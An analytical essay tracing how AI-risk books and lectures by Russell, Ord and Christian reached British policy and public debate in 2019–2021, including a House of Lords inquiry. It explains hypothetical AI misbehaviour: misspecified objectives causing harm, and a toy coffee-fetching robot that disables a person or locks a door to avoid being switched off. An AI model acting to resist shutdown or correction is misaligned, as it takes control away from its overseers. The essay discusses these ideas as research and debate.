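# How AI risk books and lectures of 2019–2021 reached policy and public debate

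## The argument, its authors and how influence can be judged

Between 2019 and 2021, three books and a series of radio lectures told general audiences that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because machines pursue objectives that people have specified wrongly. The argument was decades old, but its audience came to include members of the House of Lords, civil servants, think-tank staff and newspaper reviewers. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months AI risk was front-page news. It is hard to establish how much the earlier books and lectures had prepared people for this. Most of the relevant documents are British, so any answer applies mainly to Britain.

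Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. In October 2019 he published *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), which he wrote for general readers, though he also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. He returned to the subject in the BBC's Reith Lectures at the end of 2021.

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. The book is about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, and Ord gives a probability for each.

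Brian Christian, an American writer, followed with *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020, after interviewing many of the researchers involved. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want. Christian looked for alignment failures in software already in use, including a tool for predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend, so a reader could finish the book worried about the use of AI in courts rather than about human extinction.

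### How a fixed objective goes wrong

Russell begins with the definition AI researchers have always used, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply one and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. Other fields use it too. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit.

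The trouble starts when people supply a machine with its objective. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, pointed this out in 1960 after watching a draughts program learn to beat the man who wrote it. He warned that if people cannot easily interfere with a running machine, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Russell calls the problem of putting in the wrong purpose the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly that, and found out too late that "everything" included his food, his drink and his family. His wish was a misspecified objective, a goal that leaves out or distorts something people care about.

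Leaving something out of a machine's goal can cause harm even if the machine has no aim of attacking it. The machine will give up a great deal of the omitted thing whenever that brings it slightly closer to its goal, so Russell expects it to push whatever people forgot to mention to an extreme value. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible will do 180 miles an hour if it takes the order literally. If the passenger adds the speed limit to the order, the car will brake, accelerate and swerve as hard as it can to hold that limit through traffic, because each correction fixes only the omission the passenger thought of.

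An example with invented numbers shows why greater ability makes this worse. A company tells a machine to maximise clicks, but people value clicks minus harm. Option A brings 5 clicks and no harm, option B brings 8 clicks and 10 units of harm, and option C brings 20 clicks and 60 units of harm.

| Options the machine can find | Option it picks | Clicks | Harm | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
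| A | A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | B | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| A, B and C | C | 20 | 60 | −40 |

The objective is equally wrong in every row, but the weakest machine does no damage because it cannot find the options where the mistake matters. This illustrates the misspecification argument, which holds that a more capable machine with a misspecified objective does more harm because it finds more extreme ways to achieve it. Wiener made the same observation in 1964, when he wrote that human impotence had so far shielded people from the full effects of human folly.

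A partial repair can appear to work and then fail when the machine improves. Suppose the company notices the harm and tells the machine to subtract it, but counts it at only 40 per cent of its true weight. The machine now scores A at 5, B at 4 and C at −4, so it picks A, and the company concludes that the problem is fixed. The company then installs a better machine, which finds an option D with 60 clicks and 120 units of harm. D scores 12, so the machine picks it, and people end up with −60. The company could not have found the error by testing the new objective on the old machine.

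The arithmetic depends on which options exist. If C had brought 20 clicks and no harm, the more capable machine would have served everyone better. So the argument also needs the premise that many options that score extremely well on the stated objective score terribly on what it omits. Russell supports this more with thought experiments than with proof. In one, an AI system that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours to run its trials. In another, a system ordered to reverse ocean acidification uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A machine could predict people's objections and still have an objective that gives them no weight, which is a problem for critics who reply that a machine clever enough to do either would know better.

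Russell's main real-world example is social media. Platforms use software called recommender systems to choose which posts, videos or articles a user sees, and typically set them to maximise the chance of a click. Russell thinks such a system can do this better by changing users to make them more predictable than by just learning what they like, and he adds that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. Whether recommender systems do this is a disputed empirical question.

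Even if Russell is right about that, a news feed is a long way from catastrophe, and the company in the example could see its −40 and switch the machine off. Russell answers that a machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will act to keep itself running. Nobody has to build in an instinct for self-preservation, because a machine with almost any objective has a reason to preserve itself. Philosophers now treat this step as an argument in its own right. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call it the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, and note that it holds only under certain assumptions. The machine must be more capable than the one in the clicks example, because it has to understand its own situation and be able to act widely in the world. Russell's worst outcomes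 therefore involve what he calls general-purpose AI. Most other writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.

In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) writes that the argument requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. He sees no need to suppose that the machine becomes conscious and generates its own goals. He proposes dropping the fixed objective and building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so defer to them.

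### The older story, and why this one travelled better

An earlier case for alarm rested on speed. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any person at every such task could design a still better machine, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). In its most abrupt form, a machine's abilities rise sharply within days or weeks, leaving no time to solve the problem of control. While at Bostrom's institute, Adamczewski found in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that the case in *Superintelligence* relies on such a jump, and that later writers such as Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the jump but kept the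 worry about alignment. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) also lists Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson as doubting a very fast, discontinuous rise. Russell thinks an explosion is possible, but he allows that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and he sees no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen. The misspecification argument applies whether or not one happens. In the clicks example, the company buys a better machine rather than relying on one that improves itself.

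That made the argument easier to present to officials and general audiences, partly because they could discuss it without first accepting a forecast of runaway growth. It also helped that social media provided a familiar example. The best-known illustration in the older literature was a robot that turns the world into a paper-clip factory. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) conceded that people could dismiss this example as academic, then turned to YouTube's recommendations. Russell went from the standard model to social media in a single paragraph of *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, written for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, gave the example of a household robot that finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat. I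 suspect officials, more than most readers, would have recognised the pattern from ordinary administration, where staff can hit a target by neglecting whatever it leaves out.

The argument's reception also depended on who made it. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* retells a story from Russell's *Human Compatible*. At an off-the-record meeting, Russell guessed that superhuman AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* had the remark online with pictures of Terminator robots. A textbook author explaining a design fault was harder to sensationalise. Scott Alexander, who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described the effect in *Book Review* (2020), where he called *Human Compatible* a "bizarrely normal, respectable book" and imagined his mother nodding along to it. He also noticed that Russell had made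 the subject sound normal without leaving out the superintelligent machines.

A minister could agree with what the argument said about social media, conclude that the platforms needed regulating, and never reach the part about losing control of general-purpose AI. The argument also gave ministers little to act on. As late as 2022, Russell wrote that researchers would have to agree on designs for safe machines before policy-makers had concrete guidance on what regulation made sense.

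### Five tests of influence

When an idea turns up in a government paper a year after a book came out, the paper may owe the book nothing. Wiener's warning was sixty years old by 2020. Russell had tried out his own concerns on an audience of retired people at a London art gallery in November 2013, and had gone public the following April in a *Huffington Post* article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. Bostrom's book had been in the shops since 2014. An official writing about AI risk in 2021 had plenty of places to find it. Five tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

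1. The dates fit. The book or lecture came first, and early enough for the people drafting the document to have used it.
2. The wording matches. The document repeats a phrase, an example or a number that the book made distinctive.
3. The document names the source, for instance in a footnote or a list of evidence.
4. The same people appear in both places, because an author or a close colleague also gave evidence, advised or drafted.
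5. No rival explanation does better.

A document's date can rule out a book's influence but cannot establish it. Shared wording is stronger evidence the rarer it is. "King Midas", "standard model" in Russell's sense, or one of Ord's probabilities would point to a particular book, whereas researchers already used "alignment" and "loss of control" before any of the three books appeared. The best evidence within a document is a named source, although officials sometimes cite a respectable book to support what they had already decided. The lack of a citation proves little, since government papers often don't credit anyone.

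Many people connect these books to government, but it is easy to overrate those connections as evidence of influence. According to the Penguin paperback of Russell's *Human Compatible*, he has advised the British prime minister's office and the United Nations. The endorsements at the front include one from Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and one from Tabitha Goldstaub, head of the UK Government's AI Council, so the book did reach people close to government. But Rees had written his own book about the future and may have needed no persuading, and the note about Russell's advisory work appears in an edition reissued in 2023, which doesn't establish when he gave the advice. Brian Christian also endorsed the book, so a document that echoes both writers does not have two independent sources. When an author helps to draft a policy paper, the influence is real, but it may have come through meetings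 and acquaintance, with the book serving mostly as an introduction.

The strongest objection to simple accounts of these books' influence is that other events could explain the same effects. *The Precipice* was published in Britain on 5 March 2020, less than three weeks before the country's first Covid-19 lockdown, and the pandemic alone could have interested the government in catastrophic risks. Similarly, anything written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may be a response to ChatGPT rather than to the books.

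## The books meet reviewers and critics, 2019–2020

Members of the House of Lords had heard about AI risk before any of the three books came out. In June 2017 the House appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Bostrom gave it oral evidence later that year. The committee's report of April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, dealt mostly with more immediate matters such as access to data, skills and legal liability. It also proposed five principles for a code on AI, the fifth being that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. That principle would rule out arming a machine on purpose, but it would not obviously rule out the cancer machine in Russell's thought experiment, whose makers asked only for a cure.

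An official who wrote about superintelligence after 2019 could therefore have learned about it from Bostrom. A warning about badly chosen objectives would be better evidence of change if it appeared in the conclusions of a committee or department rather than in a witness's testimony.

### What reviewers passed on

In the month his book appeared, Russell (2019) argued in the New York Times that the danger lies in the objectives people give to machines. He tried to preempt the killer-robot story by dismissing the Hollywood plot in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. Readers of the newspaper could therefore read the argument about misspecified objectives in his own words.

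Reviews of *Human Compatible* were mostly favourable. In the Guardian, Ian Sample called it the most important AI book of the year, though James McConnachie complained in the Times that its technical parts were too difficult and its philosophical ones too easy. But even a favourable review could leave readers with a different worry from the book's own. In Times Higher Education, John Gilbey picked out its reference to *The Machine Stops*, E. M. Forster's story about people who can no longer manage without the machine that looks after them, and the suggestion that the remedy is likely to be cultural rather than technical. That danger would remain even if every machine had exactly the right objective. In Library Journal, Jim Hahn described the book as a warning of conflict between humankind and intelligent machines, which makes the machines sound like an opposing side. In *AI and forgetting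 being human*, a review for the Church Times, Vernon praised Russell for avoiding hype about fighting robots and told readers to worry about machines becoming more intelligent than people.

The most hostile review appeared in Nature, under the headline "Raging robots, hapless humans", though neither Russell's examples nor the review's account of them involved rage. The reviewer, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, accurately retold several of the examples, including the robot that cooks the cat and the system that gives everyone tumours, but struggled to see any intelligence in these machines. He objected that Russell reduces intelligence to skill in achieving a given end, then partly admits that this is not enough. Leslie thought the real control problem was restraining the people who build autonomous technology based on that definition. The review therefore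 gave Nature's readers both the misspecification argument and a case against it.

News coverage distorted the argument more. In October 2019 Russell debated Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, in public and insisted that a machine can be dangerous without hatred or a desire for power. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) summed up their debate as "will AI rise up and murder us all?" Physics Today said this sort of hyperbole made it hard for experts to discuss the dangers seriously.

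Christian's book was easier to cover without mentioning robots, because the failures it described had already happened. Shaywitz (2020) opened *'The Alignment Problem' Review*, in the Wall Street Journal, with a mid-1990s algorithm meant to help emergency doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home. The algorithm learned from more than 15,000 patients that those who also had asthma were less likely to die, which was because hospitals gave them more intensive care. It correctly predicted who would survive with existing treatment, but doctors needed to know who would survive without it. A more accurate algorithm would have had the same problem, and following its advice could have killed people.

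Shaywitz then used Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine to state the general problem, in a passage that later appeared among the endorsements for Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. This kept the central idea, but the pneumonia case gives readers no reason to fear losing control, because a doctor can overrule the advice. Ezra Klein connected the two scales of risk in The New York Times' *If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?* (2021). He called Christian's book the best he had read on AI's key technical and moral questions, and told readers that people at the forefront of the field thought AI might bring utopia or the greatest threat in human history. He also traced the phrase "alignment problem" to economics, where it described incentives that fail to produce what people intended.

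According to *Stuart Russell Human Compatible AI Roundtable*, Russell discussed his book at the 2020 meeting of the American Political Science Association with the political scientist Rob Reich; Allan Dafoe, who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. These policy specialists engaged with the book, but the roundtable isn't evidence that any of them acted on it.

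### LeCun: nobody will build in a drive to dominate

LeCun's argument with Russell began with *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article he wrote with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, and that people confuse the two because evolution gave humans both. AI did not evolve, they wrote, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

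Russell answered in a public thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. He turned his coffee example into a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A person might switch the agent off first, but the agent can press a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy always includes pressing the button.

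An example with invented numbers shows why Russell was right and what his critics meant. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the person will switch it off. The robot scores 0.95 on average if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button that disables them, so it presses the button. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button brings a 20 per cent chance that somebody destroys the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing scores only 0.8 on average. LeCun objected that designers would add safeguards to the objective. If they subtract half a point for disabling a person, pressing scores 0.5. With either change, the robot leaves the person alone. But suppose it can also lock the kitchen door so that the person can't reach the switch. If nobody thought to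 penalise that and nobody retaliates, locking the door scores 1, so the robot locks it. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

The toy model shows that self-preservation can follow from an ordinary objective, which refutes the claim that somebody has to build it in. It doesn't show how often a real machine would achieve its objective better by resisting people than by cooperating with them, and neither side offered an estimate. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so the worry applies mainly to machines with open-ended objectives.

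LeCun then stopped defending the point about drives and turned to safeguards. He said he understood Russell's reasoning but thought it mattered only if people able to design superintelligent machines were still foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He argued that designers could add terms to the objective whenever unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, much as societies correct people and companies with laws. If a machine still became dangerous, he said, a second machine built only to stop it could do so. As evidence that people do correct objectives, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

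Russell used this as evidence for his argument. Facebook had changed its objective because the old one was wrong, so a sophisticated company had put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks only fools make this mistake, but a weaker one to LeCun's claim that people notice and fix such mistakes, since Facebook did fix this one. Russell conceded it was fortunate that the company could. The example doesn't show whether people could also correct a machine that had both a reason to resist and the ability to do so.

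Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, kept the discussion civil. He suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

### Mitchell: intelligence comes with common sense

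Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Russell in the New York Times at the end of October 2019. Her essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), also ran elsewhere. She reported his argument fairly, quoting his example of a climate-control system that is supposed to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. But she rejected the picture of intelligence behind it, in which a machine could have more social skill than any person and no common sense.

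Mitchell argued that human intelligence is an integrated system. People may need emotions, desires and a sense of self to reason as widely as they do, even if these look like flaws in a reasoning machine. If so, a generally intelligent machine will develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, by living in human society, and nobody will be able to insert them. Common sense and values will temper how it pursues them. She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. People's neurons perform fast calculations all the time, but people cannot use that speed to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove her view, but she concluded that speculation about aligning superintelligent machines could not serve as a basis for policy.

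Russell had already answered a version of this in IEEE Spectrum. He relied on David Hume, who argued that reason cannot choose its own ends, and on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Russell wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had claimed that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand the trouble perfectly well and still not treat it as a problem.

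I find this reply convincing against Brooks but only partly convincing against Mitchell. It shows that understanding human values does not guarantee caring about them, as with confidence tricksters. But Hume's point is about what is logically possible, while Mitchell's claim was about what people will be able to build. If machines can only reach general intelligence through long immersion in human society, they might share human values in practice, even though other values are logically possible. Neither Russell nor Mitchell could test this in 2019. They debated each other on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. Russell defended the motion that the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of the time, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley.

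### Pinker: a clever machine would not be so stupid

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, made the objection that probably occurs to most people first. He debated it with Russell in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker thought that stories like the cancer machine were self-refuting. They require designers who would give a machine a single goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and a supposedly brilliant machine that pursues the goal regardless of everything else. Even a car, he argued, is designed to do more than go from A to B, since it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He countered Russell with Russell's own remark that engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because not falling down is part of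 what building a bridge means.

Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. However many a machine has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong wherever the designers forgot something. People asked to list what matters to them mention schools and hospitals but not the colour of the sky, yet many would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He also thought that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish", in which case the problem is how to build such a machine, and the standard model gives no method for that. He added that testing can miss faults, as when Intel tested its Pentium chip on a huge number of calculations and still missed one in its arithmetic circuitry.

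This refutes the idea that a longer list of goals or series of tests can guarantee safety, but it does not show that whatever designers leave out will be catastrophic. An orange sky would upset people, but they would survive it. Pinker could accept that every technology carries some leftover risk and still think the risk from AI too small to deserve much attention. He also worried that clever people were spending their effort on exotic scenarios when climate change, pandemics and nuclear war were real and unsolved.

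Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either make the machines safe or restrict their development. But he thought people would do this only if they talked openly about how the machines might fail, as nuclear engineers do about reactors. Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures but doubted that talk of human extinction was part of that work.

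### Ord's numbers

Unlike Russell and Christian, Ord gave the press a set of odds. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covers the main estimates in *The Precipice*. Each is the chance of an existential catastrophe from a particular cause in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
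|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord based the AI figure on two judgements. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, which he said matched the typical view of AI researchers and surveys of the public. He then gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of coming through that transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20 per cent chance of failure by 50 per cent gives the figure of 10 per cent. He chose 80 per cent largely because people working on alignment were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Unlike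 estimates of asteroid risk, the AI figure is not based on frequency data.

He called the figures order-of-magnitude estimates and did not expect his chapters to force a reader to agree with them. He published them because words such as "serious" could describe a risk of one in a million or one in ten. He said that someone who put the risk from AI at 2 per cent would not be very far from his view or have much reason to act differently. The total of 1 in 6 assumes that people respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If he had assumed that the world would carry on mostly ignoring them, he would have said 1 in 3.

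How low a reasonable estimate of the risk can be depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reported both headline figures correctly, and added that a reader who thought such unprecedented events called for more scepticism could end up at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 6. Ord told his interviewers that he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would stay in control and put the burden of proof on everyone who thought the risk was higher. He has since been more specific about timing. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave even odds of transformative AI by 2038, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and could at least double the pace of scientific progress. Mitchell had expected general intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries.

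Journalists liked 1 in 6 best of these numbers because it is also the chance of losing a round of Russian roulette. Ord used the comparison himself. Richard Lofthouse put it in the headline of an interview for Oxford's alumni, *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), and The Spectator's *Accidents waiting to happen* (2020) ended its account of Ord's odds with it. The Spectator's reviewer left out Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI and cited surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 1 in 20, perhaps because a survey seems less like one philosopher's opinion.

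The same reviewer explained the danger itself very well, fitting the whole misspecification argument into a sentence or two. He wrote that Ord was worried about machines finding solutions that followed their instructions literally but not as intended, and being powerful enough for this to be lethal, rather than about machines becoming conscious or rebelling. The definition of the risk tended to get lost. Ord's 1 in 6 covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he told Wiblin and Koehler that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction, since a machine that had taken control might well keep people alive. Yet the introduction to that interview describes 1 in 6 as humanity's chance of "being extinguished".

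Anyone who repeats "1 in 6" has almost certainly encountered Ord's work, directly or at second hand, so the figure is useful for tracing his influence in later documents. But people could also repeat it without the argument, and without mentioning objectives or even AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk.

In March 2020 most readers were thinking about pandemics, another risk in Ord's table. Scott Alexander joked in his review of *The Precipice* that Ord had spent years warning about pandemics and then could not promote his book because of one, which was also occupying the newspapers that would normally have covered it. The Guardian did print an extract from the section on pandemics, and according to Wiblin and his colleagues it was the most-read article on the paper's American site on the day the book came out.

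## Covid-19 and the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2020–2021

When Ord published *The Precipice*, the British government's official estimate was that a new infectious disease other than pandemic influenza might kill up to 100 people. The estimate came from the 2017 National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that the government plans for. By 18 November 2021, the country had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19. Both numbers appear in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of an inquiry that began during the pandemic.

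Officials had given a new disease four out of five for likelihood over the next five years, the same score as pandemic influenza, which they thought could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. The death toll from Covid-19 fell well inside that range, so their mistake was to assume that a pandemic on that scale would be influenza. In 2016 they had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe one. The same year, Exercise Alice covered a large outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Karen Reddin, a disaster specialist who took part in Cygnus, told the inquiry that the government lacked the will to act on the exercise's lessons because it had other priorities, including Brexit.

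The pandemic let people who worried about other catastrophes argue persuasively that if officials could be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand about a danger on their own list, they could also be wrong about dangers they had left off it. This argument supported improving the list more than it supported any particular estimate of the risk from AI. Planners could have learned from earlier coronavirus outbreaks, but they had no past case of a machine taking control from people to learn from.

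### A committee that already knew the subject

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 15 October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, received 99 written submissions and published its report on 3 December 2021.

One member, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and had endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible*. Lord Browne and Lord Triesman declared posts at CSER. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the committee that questioned Bostrom about AI in 2017. These connections made it easy for the argument about AI to reach this committee, but they make it hard to attribute the committee's interest in catastrophes to the books of 2019 and 2020. Rees had published a book on threats to human survival nearly two decades earlier.

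CSER also sent written evidence, in which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues used "extreme risk" to cover both existential risks and global catastrophic risks, which on some definitions must kill at least a tenth of humanity. They mentioned AI mainly as one of several technologies that needed international rules, and urged Britain to seek limits on the military use of AI, especially around nuclear weapons. The committee adopted a much broader definition, which included regional events that caused significant loss of life or widespread damage to society.

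The government's system for assessing risks was poorly suited to a danger like advanced AI. Officials kept a classified National Security Risk Assessment of about 130 risks, on which they based the public register. They scored each risk for its impact and its likelihood over the next two years. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI over a century works out at roughly 1 in 500 over two years if the risk is spread evenly. If the dangerous machines are still decades away, the two-year figure is close to zero, however high the risk may be later. Officials also made a single department responsible for each risk, but the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the process could not formally audit that department's plans.

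### Ord's three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defence*, written evidence dated 27 January 2021, Ord asked the government to separate three jobs: managing a risk, overseeing the people who manage it, and auditing the whole system. Companies already used this arrangement, particularly in finance.

Departments would be responsible for the risks. Eight new units of two to six civil servants each would work on them day to day. One unit, in the business department, would deal with AI. Its three officials would follow progress in the technology, promote safety research and bring technical experts into government. Other units would cover subjects such as biological threats, extreme climate change and the electricity grid.

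A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would oversee the departments, with an office of 11 including the adviser. The adviser would be accountable for whether departments managed their risks properly, and would need enough seniority and independence to challenge them.

A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of the government and with a staff of 13, would audit the system and advise the Deputy National Security Adviser. So if the business department neglected AI, the adviser would be expected to intervene, and if the adviser neglected it too, the institute could point this out without criticising its own work.

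Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, of which £4.12 million would pay for the three-part structure and £4.14 million for initial projects. More than half of the project money, £2.19 million, was for AI. It would pay for six experts to monitor progress in AI and its effects, and for a scheme to recruit technical specialists across government. Ord also wanted the government to fund alignment research and give selected researchers free or subsidised computing power, but left officials to work out the cost.

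A rough calculation shows how much of the case rested on his 1 in 6 estimate. Suppose the government will pay £2 million to prevent one death. The scheme would then have to prevent about four deaths a year to justify its cost. A 1 in 6 risk over a century is about 0.18 per cent a year. If a catastrophe killed all 67 million people in Britain, that would average about 120,000 deaths a year, and the scheme would pay for itself by reducing the risk by one part in 30,000. With a sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over the century, it would have to reduce the risk by about one part in 160. That reduction, though small, would be a lot to expect of a few dozen British officials when much of the danger might come from machines built in other countries.

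Ord added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. This support would have made the scheme cheaper and quicker to start. It would also have meant that people already worried about extreme risks helped fund and staff the institute judging whether the government was doing enough about them.

The misspecification argument appears in the last annex of Ord's evidence, in a list of research the government should fund. Its example is a very capable system that is told to maximise the money in a bank account and might commit crimes to do so.

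The passage makes the same argument as Russell but doesn't mention him, King Midas or the phrase "standard model". For further detail, Ord referred the committee to an article from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and to two other sources on AI research. He said experts at his institute and at CSER had prepared the recommendations. The passage shows that the argument reached Parliament through the researchers who worked on it, but does not show that it came from Russell's book.

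It was also easy to miss, because the opening one-page summary gave the 1 in 6 figure and listed "unaligned artificial general intelligence" among the causes, but did not explain what would make a machine unaligned or why that would be dangerous.

Later that year, in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, Ord (2021) assigned oversight to a Chief Risk Officer instead of a Deputy National Security Adviser. He also sounded more confident about his odds. In January he had written of "very roughly" a one in six chance and warned that other experts would differ. In the new version he changed "very roughly" to "roughly", dropped the warning, and wrote that he had calculated the figure rather than estimated it, although the table still labelled the numbers rough estimates. He also helped write *Future Proof*, a think-tank report published in June 2021.

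### The session on AI

On 13 January 2021, two weeks before the date on Ord's evidence, the committee held a session on technological risk. The transcript, the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), records evidence from Simon Beard of CSER; Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge; Caroline Gorski, who ran Rolls-Royce's R2 Data Labs; and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

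They mostly discussed AI that already existed. Thornhill had been experimenting with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before the one behind ChatGPT, and worried that such systems would increase disinformation. Beard described how attackers could use AI to deceive people, who are often the weakest point in a computer system's defences. Cave warned that automation could make the health service and the energy grid harder to understand and oversee, which was the closest anyone came to discussing loss of control.

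Cave mainly objected to how officials classified risks. He compared AI to steam power and imagined a committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. Its members might have made rules about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the creation of a new working class. He wanted officials to start with outcomes they hoped to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each more likely. That method could have led them to consider loss of control, but only if somebody had listed it as an outcome to avoid.

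Gorski came closest to describing a misspecified objective. She distinguished fairness, trustworthiness and safety. An algorithm was fair if it did not reinforce existing prejudice, and trustworthy if it kept behaving as its developers expected, even as it learned. But she pointed out that an AI could do appalling things exactly as programmed, so developers also had to ask whether its results harmed people. She thought this question applied to YouTube as much as to Tesla.

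But Gorski did not say that the harm might grow with the machine's ability, or that the machine might resist correction. Without those claims, her point supports checking AI products carefully but gives no particular reason to fear more capable machines.

Nobody mentioned Ord, and Russell came up only once, when Lord Triesman asked how to improve public understanding of AI. Thornhill replied that experts disagreed, with Russell and Rodney Brooks at opposite ends of the spectrum on existential risk. He did not explain either man's reasons. Lord Rees, who probably knew more about existential risk than anyone else on the committee, then asked the next question, which was whether AI would make cyberattacks worse.

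Another possible sign of Russell's influence came at the end of the session, when the committee asked each witness for one recommendation. Beard said that engineers should treat safety as part of their work, and recalled a father who built bridges and never called them "non-collapsing bridges". Russell had often made the same comparison. Beard may have picked it up from him, but as a bridge-builder's child could easily have come to it independently.

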